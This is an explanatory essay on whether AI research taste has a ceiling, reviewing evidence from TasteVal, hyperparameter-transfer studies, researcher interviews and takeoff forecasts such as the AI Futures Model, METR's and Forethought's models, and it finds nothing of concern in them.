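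AI research meets both conditions. In an example from Epoch AI, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring several very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The star has only 1.5 times the hit rate but may be worth much more to the laboratory. Star researchers may also earn more because they manage teams, or because they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run.

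*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein's career to make an argument similar to the Tastularity post's. Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but he achieved far more, and his brain didn't need three times as much training as theirs. If a slight advantage lets someone solve problems that nobody else can, a slight further improvement might also be worth a lot. But scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even when others were close behind, so fame is a poor measure of how much one person added.

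Luck could also produce a tenfold gap. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers each test one idea, and the gains have tails as fat as those Azevedo and colleagues estimated for search improvements at Bing (α = 1.15). A result ten times as rare is then 10^(1/1.15), or about 7.4, times as large. A one-in-1,000 result would be about 55 times as large as a one-in-ten result, even though no researcher had better taste. Averaging over a career reduces the effect of luck, but with tails this fat, one success can still outweigh all of a researcher's other work.

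Distinguishing skill from luck requires giving different researchers the same problems and seeing who does well repeatedly. TasteVal did this for AI models, and the most efficient model had more than 70 times GPT-4's compute multiplier. This is better evidence than careers or salaries that minds can differ greatly in taste. However, most of that range lies below the human experts, so it is weak evidence of how far above them a model could go.

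A large gap in taste also doesn't require a large gap in any one skill. Epoch AI notes that if research depends on many skills whose effects multiply, a few people will be far ahead of the rest. Someone who was 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of six such skills would be about 11 times as productive. Low ceilings on individual skills could therefore leave an AI system a lot of room to improve overall. If each of the six skills had a ceiling at twice the level of the best human, a system that reached all six ceilings would be 64 times as productive as that person.

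The weakest step may be the claim that researchers have almost the same experience. Two people might both have worked for ten years, but one might have seen the results of thousands of large training runs while the other saw none. Some of the difference in their taste would then come from data that a better brain wouldn't supply.

### Learning taste from thousands of results

A commenter in the same discussion suggests a way to give AI systems far more of this experience. A laboratory would train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large. The laboratory could then use the model to estimate how much it would learn from each proposed experiment, and skip those whose results were nearly certain. The commenter thinks training very good taste might be somewhat tricky but doesn't seem that hard, because experiments provide fairly clean feedback.

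A researcher who predicted one experimental result every working day would need about 40 years to make 10,000 predictions. A model can get that much practice in training, and every copy of it then benefits.

Small experiments are cheap enough to supply the training data. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 ran about 24 experiments in 40 hours of chip time, or about 1.7 hours and $4 each at the prices Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. Ten thousand would cost about $42,000. A laboratory can't run even a hundred frontier-scale experiments for this purpose, so most of the data has to come from small models, although good judgement saves the most compute on large ones.

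The early results fit the reply's prediction only for experiments like those in the training data. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained lost its whole advantage over GPT-5 on pairs from other fields, so it had apparently learned much more about particular benchmarks than about research in general.

This kind of training also needs outcomes that a computer can score. In discussing their TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues distinguish research whose results are easy to verify from research that people have to judge. They expect developers to build tests for easily verified research and train models to do well on them by default, so taste for that research should improve quickly. Taste for choosing important questions may improve more slowly, since nobody can supply 10,000 agreed answers to train on.

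### Taste goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut's account of taste in *You can't skip exploration* leads to different conclusions. He describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, so researchers get it mainly from experiments. General habits such as curiosity and careful planning transfer between fields, but knowing what counts as a surprising result in a field takes experience there. Even the fastest and best reasoner would need to run experiments to learn facts that nobody yet knew.

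In comments elsewhere, Sourbut describes taste as a stock that depreciates. As researchers learn more, they move on to larger models, new architectures and new training methods, and their old rules of thumb become less reliable. Taste depreciates more slowly the further it generalises. If lessons from small models still held for models a thousand times larger, they would stay useful for a long time.

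For example, suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year and each result stays useful for five years on average. At any time it has about 5,000 useful results to learn from. Now suppose AI researchers speed everything up tenfold, so the laboratory runs 10,000 experiments a year and its field changes ten times as fast. Each result then stays useful for six months, so the laboratory still has about 5,000 useful results. It makes progress ten times as fast, but running more experiments hasn't improved its taste.

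If a laboratory learned twice as much from each experiment and the field kept changing at the same rate, its stock of useful knowledge would double. But if progress is proportional to that stock, better taste also makes the field change faster, and the stock levels off at √2 times its old size, about 41% larger. On these assumptions, the laboratory has to learn four times as much from each experiment to double its taste.

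The forecasting model that Lin and colleagues trained needed regular new results to stay accurate as the suggested experiments changed.

Sourbut thinks that AI systems could learn much of people's existing research taste from textbooks, research logs and interviews with experts, but that this would be a one-time boost and would probably leave them short of the frontier. Systems that learned from their own experiments could keep improving. They would also have advantages over people, because copies could share every observation directly and think much longer about each result. Sourbut is unsure how high taste could go, and so disagrees with the Tastularity argument mainly about what an AI system needs to improve its taste.

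### Thinking longer without new data

A very fast AI system could spend the equivalent of years planning each experiment. In *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* (2025), Sourbut concludes that if no new data arrives during the planning, the benefit usually grows no faster than the logarithm of the effort. A plan made in a day should be much better than one made in a second, but a plan that took a century would be barely better than one that took a year.

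One way to use extra thinking is to generate n proposals and pick the best. Let X be the quality of a random proposal and M(t) the average of e^(tX), for some positive number t. Then

e^(t × average best) ≤ average of e^(t × best) ≤ n × M(t).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

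average best ≤ (ln n + ln M(t)) / t.

The quality of the best of n proposals can therefore grow no faster than ln n, whatever the distribution of quality, as long as M(t) is finite. If quality follows a bell curve, the growth is even slower. Going from 1,000 proposals to a million raises the best from 3.24 to only 4.86 standard deviations above average, even if the thinker can always recognise the best one.

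Following more lines of thought can bring even less. If the most promising line is worth 1 unit, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Planning further ahead also takes much more thinking. With ten options at every step, looking one more step ahead takes ten times as much. If good judgement leaves only three options at each step, the same tenfold increase lets the planner look about two more steps ahead. Taste greatly reduces the thinking needed, but the amount still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

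The exception is a fat-tailed distribution of proposals, for which M(t) is infinite. If α is 2, the best of n proposals improves in proportion to √n, so generating 100 times as many proposals makes the best one ten times as good. But the thinker has to recognise the best proposal without running it, and a rare, extremely good idea may look a lot like a mistake.

Current models still seem to benefit from more thinking. More thinking made Claude Opus 5.0 more efficient in TasteVal, but the model saw new results after each experiment, so this wasn't a test of thinking without data.

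### A limit that remains without noise

The need for data would limit taste even if experiments had no noise. Suppose a training method has ten optional features, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, and running any combination once reveals its exact value. If each feature always adds or subtracts a fixed amount, a researcher needs only 11 runs to work out all 1,024 results: one with no features and one with each feature alone. If pairs of features can also interact, the number rises to 56. If each combination's value is unrelated to the others, a researcher who had tried 1,023 of them would still know nothing about the last.

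Understanding therefore reveals structure that makes some experiments unnecessary. A researcher who knew that the effects are additive could skip 99% of the runs. But somebody has to establish that first, by experiment or by deriving it from what is already known.

Answering a question also takes some minimum number of experiments. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Whichever experiment the researcher chooses, one outcome will rule out at most half of the remaining explanations, so even perfect choices take about ten experiments on average. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500, so perfect choices would make the researcher about 50 times as efficient but wouldn't remove the need for experiments. The number could be lower if each experiment revealed more than success or failure, such as a full loss curve.

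The last step of the Tastularity argument, designing the next system without new experiments, would work only if existing results already ruled out the alternatives. That is plausible for many modest changes, since labs have records of huge numbers of runs and probably haven't drawn every useful conclusion from them. It is much less plausible for an effect that appears only in models larger than anyone has trained.

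### Rules for carrying settings between model sizes

Researchers have already replaced some trial and error with theory when choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small network is often wrong for a large one, and searching at full size takes a great deal of compute.

A set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP, is supposed to solve this problem. Researchers tune a small model, then use the rules to convert its settings for a larger one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory.

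In a typical layer, each unit adds up signals from n other units, where n is the width of the network. If one training step moves all n weights by an amount η in a helpful direction, the sum moves by up to n × η. To keep that change the same size in a wider network, a researcher has to make η proportional to 1/n, so a network 16 times as wide needs a sixteenth of the learning rate in those layers.

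The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of adding n signals, so its learning rate should stay the same as the network gets wider. The standard method reduces that learning rate too, so the embedding layer of a very wide network learns too slowly.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tests which of the four differences between μP and the standard method matter by training language models with all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's benefit came from the embedding layer's learning rate. Changing that setting in the standard method made hyperparameters transfer about as well as they do with μP, and undoing the change in μP made training unstable again.

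The theory had therefore given a useful rule partly for the wrong reasons. It assumes the network's width is much larger than the number of training steps, but real runs are closer to the opposite. It also assumes that the amount of data stays fixed as the network grows, and that weight changes line up fully with the signals passing through the network, which Kalra and Barkeshli note doesn't happen in practice. Researchers needed experiments to find out why the rule worked anyway.

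### Where the rules save compute and where they fail

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared μP with a purely empirical method. The largest model was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had 12 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers considered seven learning rates, and testing each at full size would have taken seven full runs.

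For the empirical method, they tried the learning rates on four smaller models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, using about 120 billion tokens for each. If the compute for a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the whole search cost about as much as one full run. They then fitted a formula in which the best learning rate is proportional to

N^−0.22 × D^−0.35,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Quadrupling both cuts the best learning rate by slightly more than half. The formula fitted the small experiments well (R² = 0.96), and researchers can use it again for other model sizes without repeating the search.

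For μP, Zhou's team tuned a single model with 2 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens, so each trial took about a fifteenth of the compute of a full run. But at both 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, models trained with the resulting settings scored lower on general knowledge exams in English and Chinese than models trained with the formula's settings.

Zhou and colleagues also found that giving the embedding layer its own learning rate made almost no difference once they had a good learning rate for the whole network. Kalra and Barkeshli, however, found this setting crucial. The two teams used different kinds of network and different training schedules, and either difference might explain the disagreement. For now, a laboratory that read both papers would still have to run its own experiments to know which to follow.

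Transfer has worked in other mixture-of-experts models. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and spread of initial parameter values carried over between models of different sizes and shapes when the number of training tokens and the share of active experts stayed fixed. Laboratories usually train larger models on more data, so they also need rules for adjusting these settings as the amount of data grows.

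Researchers have repeatedly had to extend the original rules for width to cover deeper networks, longer training and mixture-of-experts layers. *DistP* (2026) extends them to local-update training, in which separate workers train for a while before combining their results. This is the kind of depreciation Sourbut describes, since the old rule became unreliable whenever the training method changed. But researchers could extend the theory each time instead of starting again, so its lessons probably lasted longer than a list of good learning rates would have.

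These rules can indirectly raise the hit rate for ideas about architecture and data, though they don't tell anyone which architecture or data to use. Ma found that much of the claimed advantage of new optimizers disappeared after careful tuning, so a laboratory that knows the right settings in advance is less likely to use compute on a false improvement.

### What AI researchers expect

A few researchers have estimated how much more a laboratory could learn from the same compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing every employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its compute for experiments would keep growing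 at its recent pace.

The researchers thought progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty. The table gives their individual estimates. The first column of figures comes from questions such as how long ten years of normal progress would take, and the other two give the effect on the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
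|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | About 3 times | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

Most of them expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint. They disagreed much more about experiment design, where their estimates of the speedup ranged from 10% to fivefold.

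One researcher said that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit because the results are noisy, and that many people already do it well. Another comment was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". This ceiling argument deserves some weight because it comes from people with direct experience of the work. But the researcher who blamed noise also said that past experiments give only limited guidance about what to try next. Forecasters trained on past results have since done much better than untrained ones, so past experiments now look like a more useful guide, at least to similar experiments.

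The more optimistic researchers didn't dispute that results are noisy. One expected gains from AI systems that could read the entire research literature. Another thought the value of experiments follows a power law, and that the AI workforce might run more of the best ones. A third considered it a bug to run a correct program to answer a misguided question, and thought avoiding all such mistakes would save a lot.

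They also disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Some methods work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training with human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3. If so, a laboratory that tested it only on GPT-2 would have rejected one of the most useful ideas in the field. Choosing the smallest scale that will still give an informative result is therefore a valuable part of taste, and theory could improve that choice.

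Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their overall estimates imply strongly diminishing returns to labour. If 900 times as much labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by only about 1.3 to 2.8. However, the copies in the scenario had the same skills as the people they replaced, so the estimates include the benefit of thinking longer about each experiment but not the benefit of having learned from tens of thousands of results that no employee had seen.

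## How much do forecasts of AI takeoff depend on a ceiling?

Most forecasts of AI takeoff do not model research taste separately. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, does, and its fastest takeoffs usually depend on taste. The announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides progress into three stages. AI systems first take over all of a laboratory's coding, then match the taste of its best researcher, and finally improve themselves without human help. By the last stage, compute for experiments is the main constraint, so further acceleration depends mostly on better taste.

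### The equations

The model multiplies two quantities to get a laboratory's research effort:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput.

If taste doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, research effort doubles. That effort raises software efficiency, S, which measures how much AI capability the laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort.

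Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is research effort divided by S^β. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.4, the laboratory needs about 1.32 times as much research effort each time S doubles to keep the same growth rate.

Taste also depends on S, because more capable AI systems have better taste. In the model, taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by S. If training compute and experiment throughput stay fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, and so

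growth rate ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m−β).

If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth speeds up. This is the taste-only singularity. If m is smaller than β, software efficiency keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose parameter values that produced a taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research would take 20% longer than the last. That means m is about 79% of β in the equations above, so a moderate change in either number could make each doubling take less time than the last instead of more.

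### How much taste can a mind have?

The developers assume that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve among human researchers, and that someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by about 1.5, so someone at the 99.9th percentile has only about 2.2 times the taste of someone at the 90th, much smaller than the tenfold gap in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*.

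AI systems continue along the same curve beyond the human range. Each doubling of effective compute moves them up by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation is worth as much as it is within the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have roughly 50 times that researcher's taste.

Nobody has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, so the figure of 50 is an extrapolation. The developers have a little evidence that the curve keeps its shape within the human range. In a survey with 12 respondents, a standard deviation was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This is weak evidence against a ceiling just above today's best researchers, and almost no evidence for or against one at ten times their level.

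The extrapolation matters because of how the developers define their milestones. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the laboratory's best human is twice that human's lead over the median. If the leads are in standard deviations, such a researcher would be about nine standard deviations above the median and have nearly 14 times the best human's taste. A ceiling at ten times the best human's taste would rule out this milestone, however much compute the laboratory had.

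The model limits taste, which stays close to the exponential curve around the human range, then grows more slowly and levels off at what the announcement calls "the limits of intelligence". The announcement's account of takeoff gives no value for this limit and doesn't mention experimental noise as a reason for it. The developers leave the limit out when determining whether a taste-only singularity occurs. They say the limit slows progress somewhat but usually doesn't greatly affect the takeoff to superintelligence. For that to be true, the limit must usually be well above 14 times the best human's taste, whereas the ceiling argument concerns limits far below that.

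### What a cap does to the acceleration

The equations can show the effect of a lower ceiling. Suppose that m is 0.5 and β is 0.4, which are illustrative values rather than estimates. There is then a taste-only singularity. If training compute and experiment throughput stay constant, growth is proportional to S^0.1, so a 100-fold increase in S makes growth about 1.6 times as fast.

Suppose that taste can't exceed ten times its starting level. Taste is proportional to S^0.5, so the cap has no effect until S has risen 100-fold. After that, taste stays constant while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls in proportion to 1/S^0.4. It returns to its starting value when S is about 316 times its original level.

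With a cap of 100, taste improves until S has risen 10,000-fold, and growth peaks at about 2.5 times its starting rate. The table compares several caps. The last two columns assume that S initially grows at a rate that would double it every year.

| Highest possible taste (start = 1) | Peak growth rate (start = 1) | S at the peak | Years until S reaches 100 | Years until S reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
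| 1 (no improvement) | 1 | 1 | 19 | 140 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 4 | 10 | 71 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 100 | 5.3 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

Only m and β determine whether growth accelerates at the start, while the cap determines how long the acceleration lasts. If taste can reach K times its starting level, S rises by a factor of K^(1/m) before the cap takes effect, and growth peaks at K^(1−β/m) times its starting rate. This multiple is always less than K because ideas get harder to find while taste improves. Raising K from 10 to 100 raises peak growth by only about 60%.

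The peak growth rate understates how much better taste helps. With a cap of 10, growth is never more than 1.6 times as fast as at the start, yet the laboratory achieves a 100-fold improvement in about 5 years instead of 19. Better taste helps mostly by preventing a slowdown. Even a cap of 2, which would rule out any dramatic acceleration, roughly halves the time needed.

Sharp caps are unrealistic, though. Taste would more likely improve less and less as it approached a limit, so the limit would affect growth much sooner. Suppose m shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so that it equals 0.5 × (1 − taste/K), where K is the limit. With a limit of 10, m falls below β once taste has doubled, and growth peaks 5% above its starting rate. With a limit of 100, growth accelerates until taste is 20 times its starting level, and peaks at about 1.5 times its starting rate. With a limit of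 5 or less, m is never above β, and growth doesn't accelerate at all.

A ceiling on research taste can prevent a singularity driven by better taste alone if it is close enough to slow improvement from the beginning. The best evidence of whether it is that close is how fast taste is improving now, as AI systems pass human experts. If the ceiling is just above expert level, we should already see the improvement slowing.

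### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the developers' guess at the rate of improvement in the AI Futures Model with the rate measured by TasteVal. To do this, they related taste to general capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain in ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before then.

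Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the model, had assumed about 8 points per doubling in his August 2026 parameters. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with his other parameters.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

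A rough conversion shows why the change is so large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate equivalent to 4.5 index points for each doubling of training compute. If software improvements count the same way, m is about 0.56 using Kokotajlo's figure, about 1 using TasteVal's, and only about 0.3 using the rate before December 2025. Plausible values of β lie roughly between 0.3 and 1, so raising m from the middle of that range to the top produces a singularity in most simulations.

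Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points throughout the simulations, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as quickly. They also assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on problems that fit on one chip.

The first of these assumptions leaves out the slowdown that an approaching ceiling would cause. The rate has also changed before, and the current one is estimated from less than a year of models. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the value Kokotajlo was using. The evidence favours faster improvement than he assumed but doesn't establish it.

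TasteVal also uses a different unit from the AI Futures Model, measuring how much compute a researcher saves rather than how much research effort they add. The two are equivalent if a researcher with a multiplier of 2 finishes every project in half the time, as Jaffe and Sherburn's definition suggests. But if that multiplier is no more useful than a second set of chips, it adds less than double the research effort in the model, which has diminishing returns to compute. By default, doubling the chips for experiments multiplies research effort by at most 2^0.65, or about 1.57. On this second reading, taste would double only every 7 points or so, which is close to Kokotajlo's assumption.

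If taste improves faster, it also reaches any ceiling sooner. With m at 1 and β at 0.4, taste would reach a cap of 10 when S had risen only tenfold, and growth would peak at about 4 times its starting rate. Such a cap should also show up soon in TasteVal if the trend of one doubling every three months continues. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so models would reach 10 about six months after its release and 100 after about 16 months. A multiplier that stopped rising near 10 would be evidence of a ceiling, but a stop in the twenties would be harder to interpret because TasteVal limits the multiplier to roughly 24.

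### If taste stops at the human level

In the strongest version of the ceiling argument, superhuman taste would add almost nothing. Even then, AI systems could bring everyone's taste up to the level of the best person. The AI Futures Model treats a laboratory's taste as the average over its researchers, with AI systems replacing the people they surpass. On its scale, if every researcher had 99.9th-percentile taste, the average would be about 3.4 times that of an ordinary human team.

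*AI 2027*, an earlier forecast from the same project, estimated a much larger effect from this step. It predicted that AI systems matching the best human coders would make software progress 5 times as fast, and that systems also matching the best researchers would make it 417 times as fast. Neither figure requires taste better than the best human's. The project's newer model gives much less optimistic results overall, which suggests that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

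A forecast can also leave out superhuman taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. It treats taste in the early stages as part of the planning that coding requires and ignores any later improvement in taste.

METR deliberately made some assumptions that slow progress in its simulations. For example, AI never automates every task, and people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace. In the median simulation, AI still automates more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

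If AI does 99% of the tasks, for instance, people can spend all their time on the other 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. But research also needs compute, so with a labour exponent of 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, progress becomes only about 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2). Much of the remaining growth comes from compute, which METR assumes will grow 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

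These results show that a ceiling at the human level wouldn't prevent very rapid progress, provided that compute keeps growing and AI systems can do nearly everything human researchers do. But the model can't show what happens after that, because it has no way for growth to accelerate as it does in a taste-only singularity. METR says that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

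Before AI automates most research, uncertainty about taste also matters less than other uncertainties. METR points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. TasteVal's effect on the median date of superintelligence was about as large as that revision.

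### Counting better ideas as more researchers

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) models every improvement in AI, including better judgement, as an equivalent number of extra researchers, so it has no separate term for taste. If a smarter AI speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, the model counts this as one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity that training an AI with twice the effective compute is equivalent to about two such doublings, or four times as many copies.

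This is a reasonable way to use the data that exist, but it can hide the effect of taste. Many copies of a mediocre researcher may all choose the same bad experiments, so perhaps no number of them would match one researcher who knows which experiment to run. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes a similar point, calling parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of taste.

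Forethought's model does have an explicit ceiling, but it is on software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They think better data and learning algorithms could then make software four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than the human brain. In total, AI software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limit.

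That limit would apply even to a researcher with perfect taste and noise-free experiments, because at some point no better software would exist.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling.

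Acceleration therefore ends long before software reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. With the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the median estimate, this happens when software is about 70 times as good as at the start. At the median estimate for diminishing returns to parallel work, the pace at that point is only about 12% above its initial level. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over research and software progress rises to about eight times its recent pace.

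Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A ceiling on taste could lower those chances by making the initial jump smaller, and by reducing r, because each gain in capability would be worth fewer extra researchers. The model doesn't show how large either effect would be, since its parameters don't separate taste from speed and numbers.

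### Taste as a number of draws

An older takeoff model builds in diminishing returns to research taste. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, a research team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the highest expected benefit relative to the researcher time it requires. A team with a taste of 100, for example, runs the best of 100 random draws.

This model again involves picking the best of many ideas, with a perfect forecaster and a varying number of ideas. The ideas' values are lognormal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. If those logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, raising taste from 10 to 100 would make the chosen experiment about 2.6 times as valuable, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 would make it 2.1 times as valuable.

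In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, ten times as much taste always means ten times as much research effort. The two scales don't conflict, because they are different definitions of taste. But a forecaster who measured taste as a number of draws and then used that number as a direct multiplier would greatly overestimate the effect of taste. The older model also has a firm ceiling, since nobody can do better than the best experiment in a fixed pool.

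### When a ceiling decides the outcome

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute, which is a narrower question than the other forecasters ask. Their answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better AI does more research, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. If the product of the elasticities around this loop is greater than 1, progress accelerates.

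With their estimates for the other steps, the loop sustains itself only if each additional ECI point increases research effort by at least 15%. They calculate the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models gained 16 points after early 2025, so this works out to about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the loop was probably well short of sustaining itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

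Their formula for AI labour is C^γ × K, where K is the compute spent on running AI researchers and C is a general measure of the researchers' capability, which includes taste. They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain in ECI is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more AI researchers. They also mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck, but leave modelling taste properly to future work.

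Limits appear in these forecasts as elasticities that fall over time. Suppose that two processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, the total would only halve. Some algorithms also have low ceilings. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve something else. Research that is easy to check might speed up first.

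Jaffe and Sherburn add taste to this model as a separate effect. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. They find that if a laboratory spends nothing on human researchers, its progress sustains itself whenever γ is above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. If people still account for a third of spending, self-sustaining progress is much harder to achieve, and it is impossible for any plausible γ once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

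In the same calculation, suppose that a fully automated laboratory divides its budget equally between experiments and AI researchers, and that γ is 0.25. Each ECI point then increases research effort by about 7.5% through better taste and 12.5% through better AI researchers. The total of 20% is above the 15% threshold. If taste has reached its ceiling, only the 12.5% remains, and the acceleration can't sustain itself.

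Without better taste, even a γ of 0.3 would be enough only if more than half of the research budget went to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. But they found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, so nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether they would pass this threshold if taste hit a ceiling.
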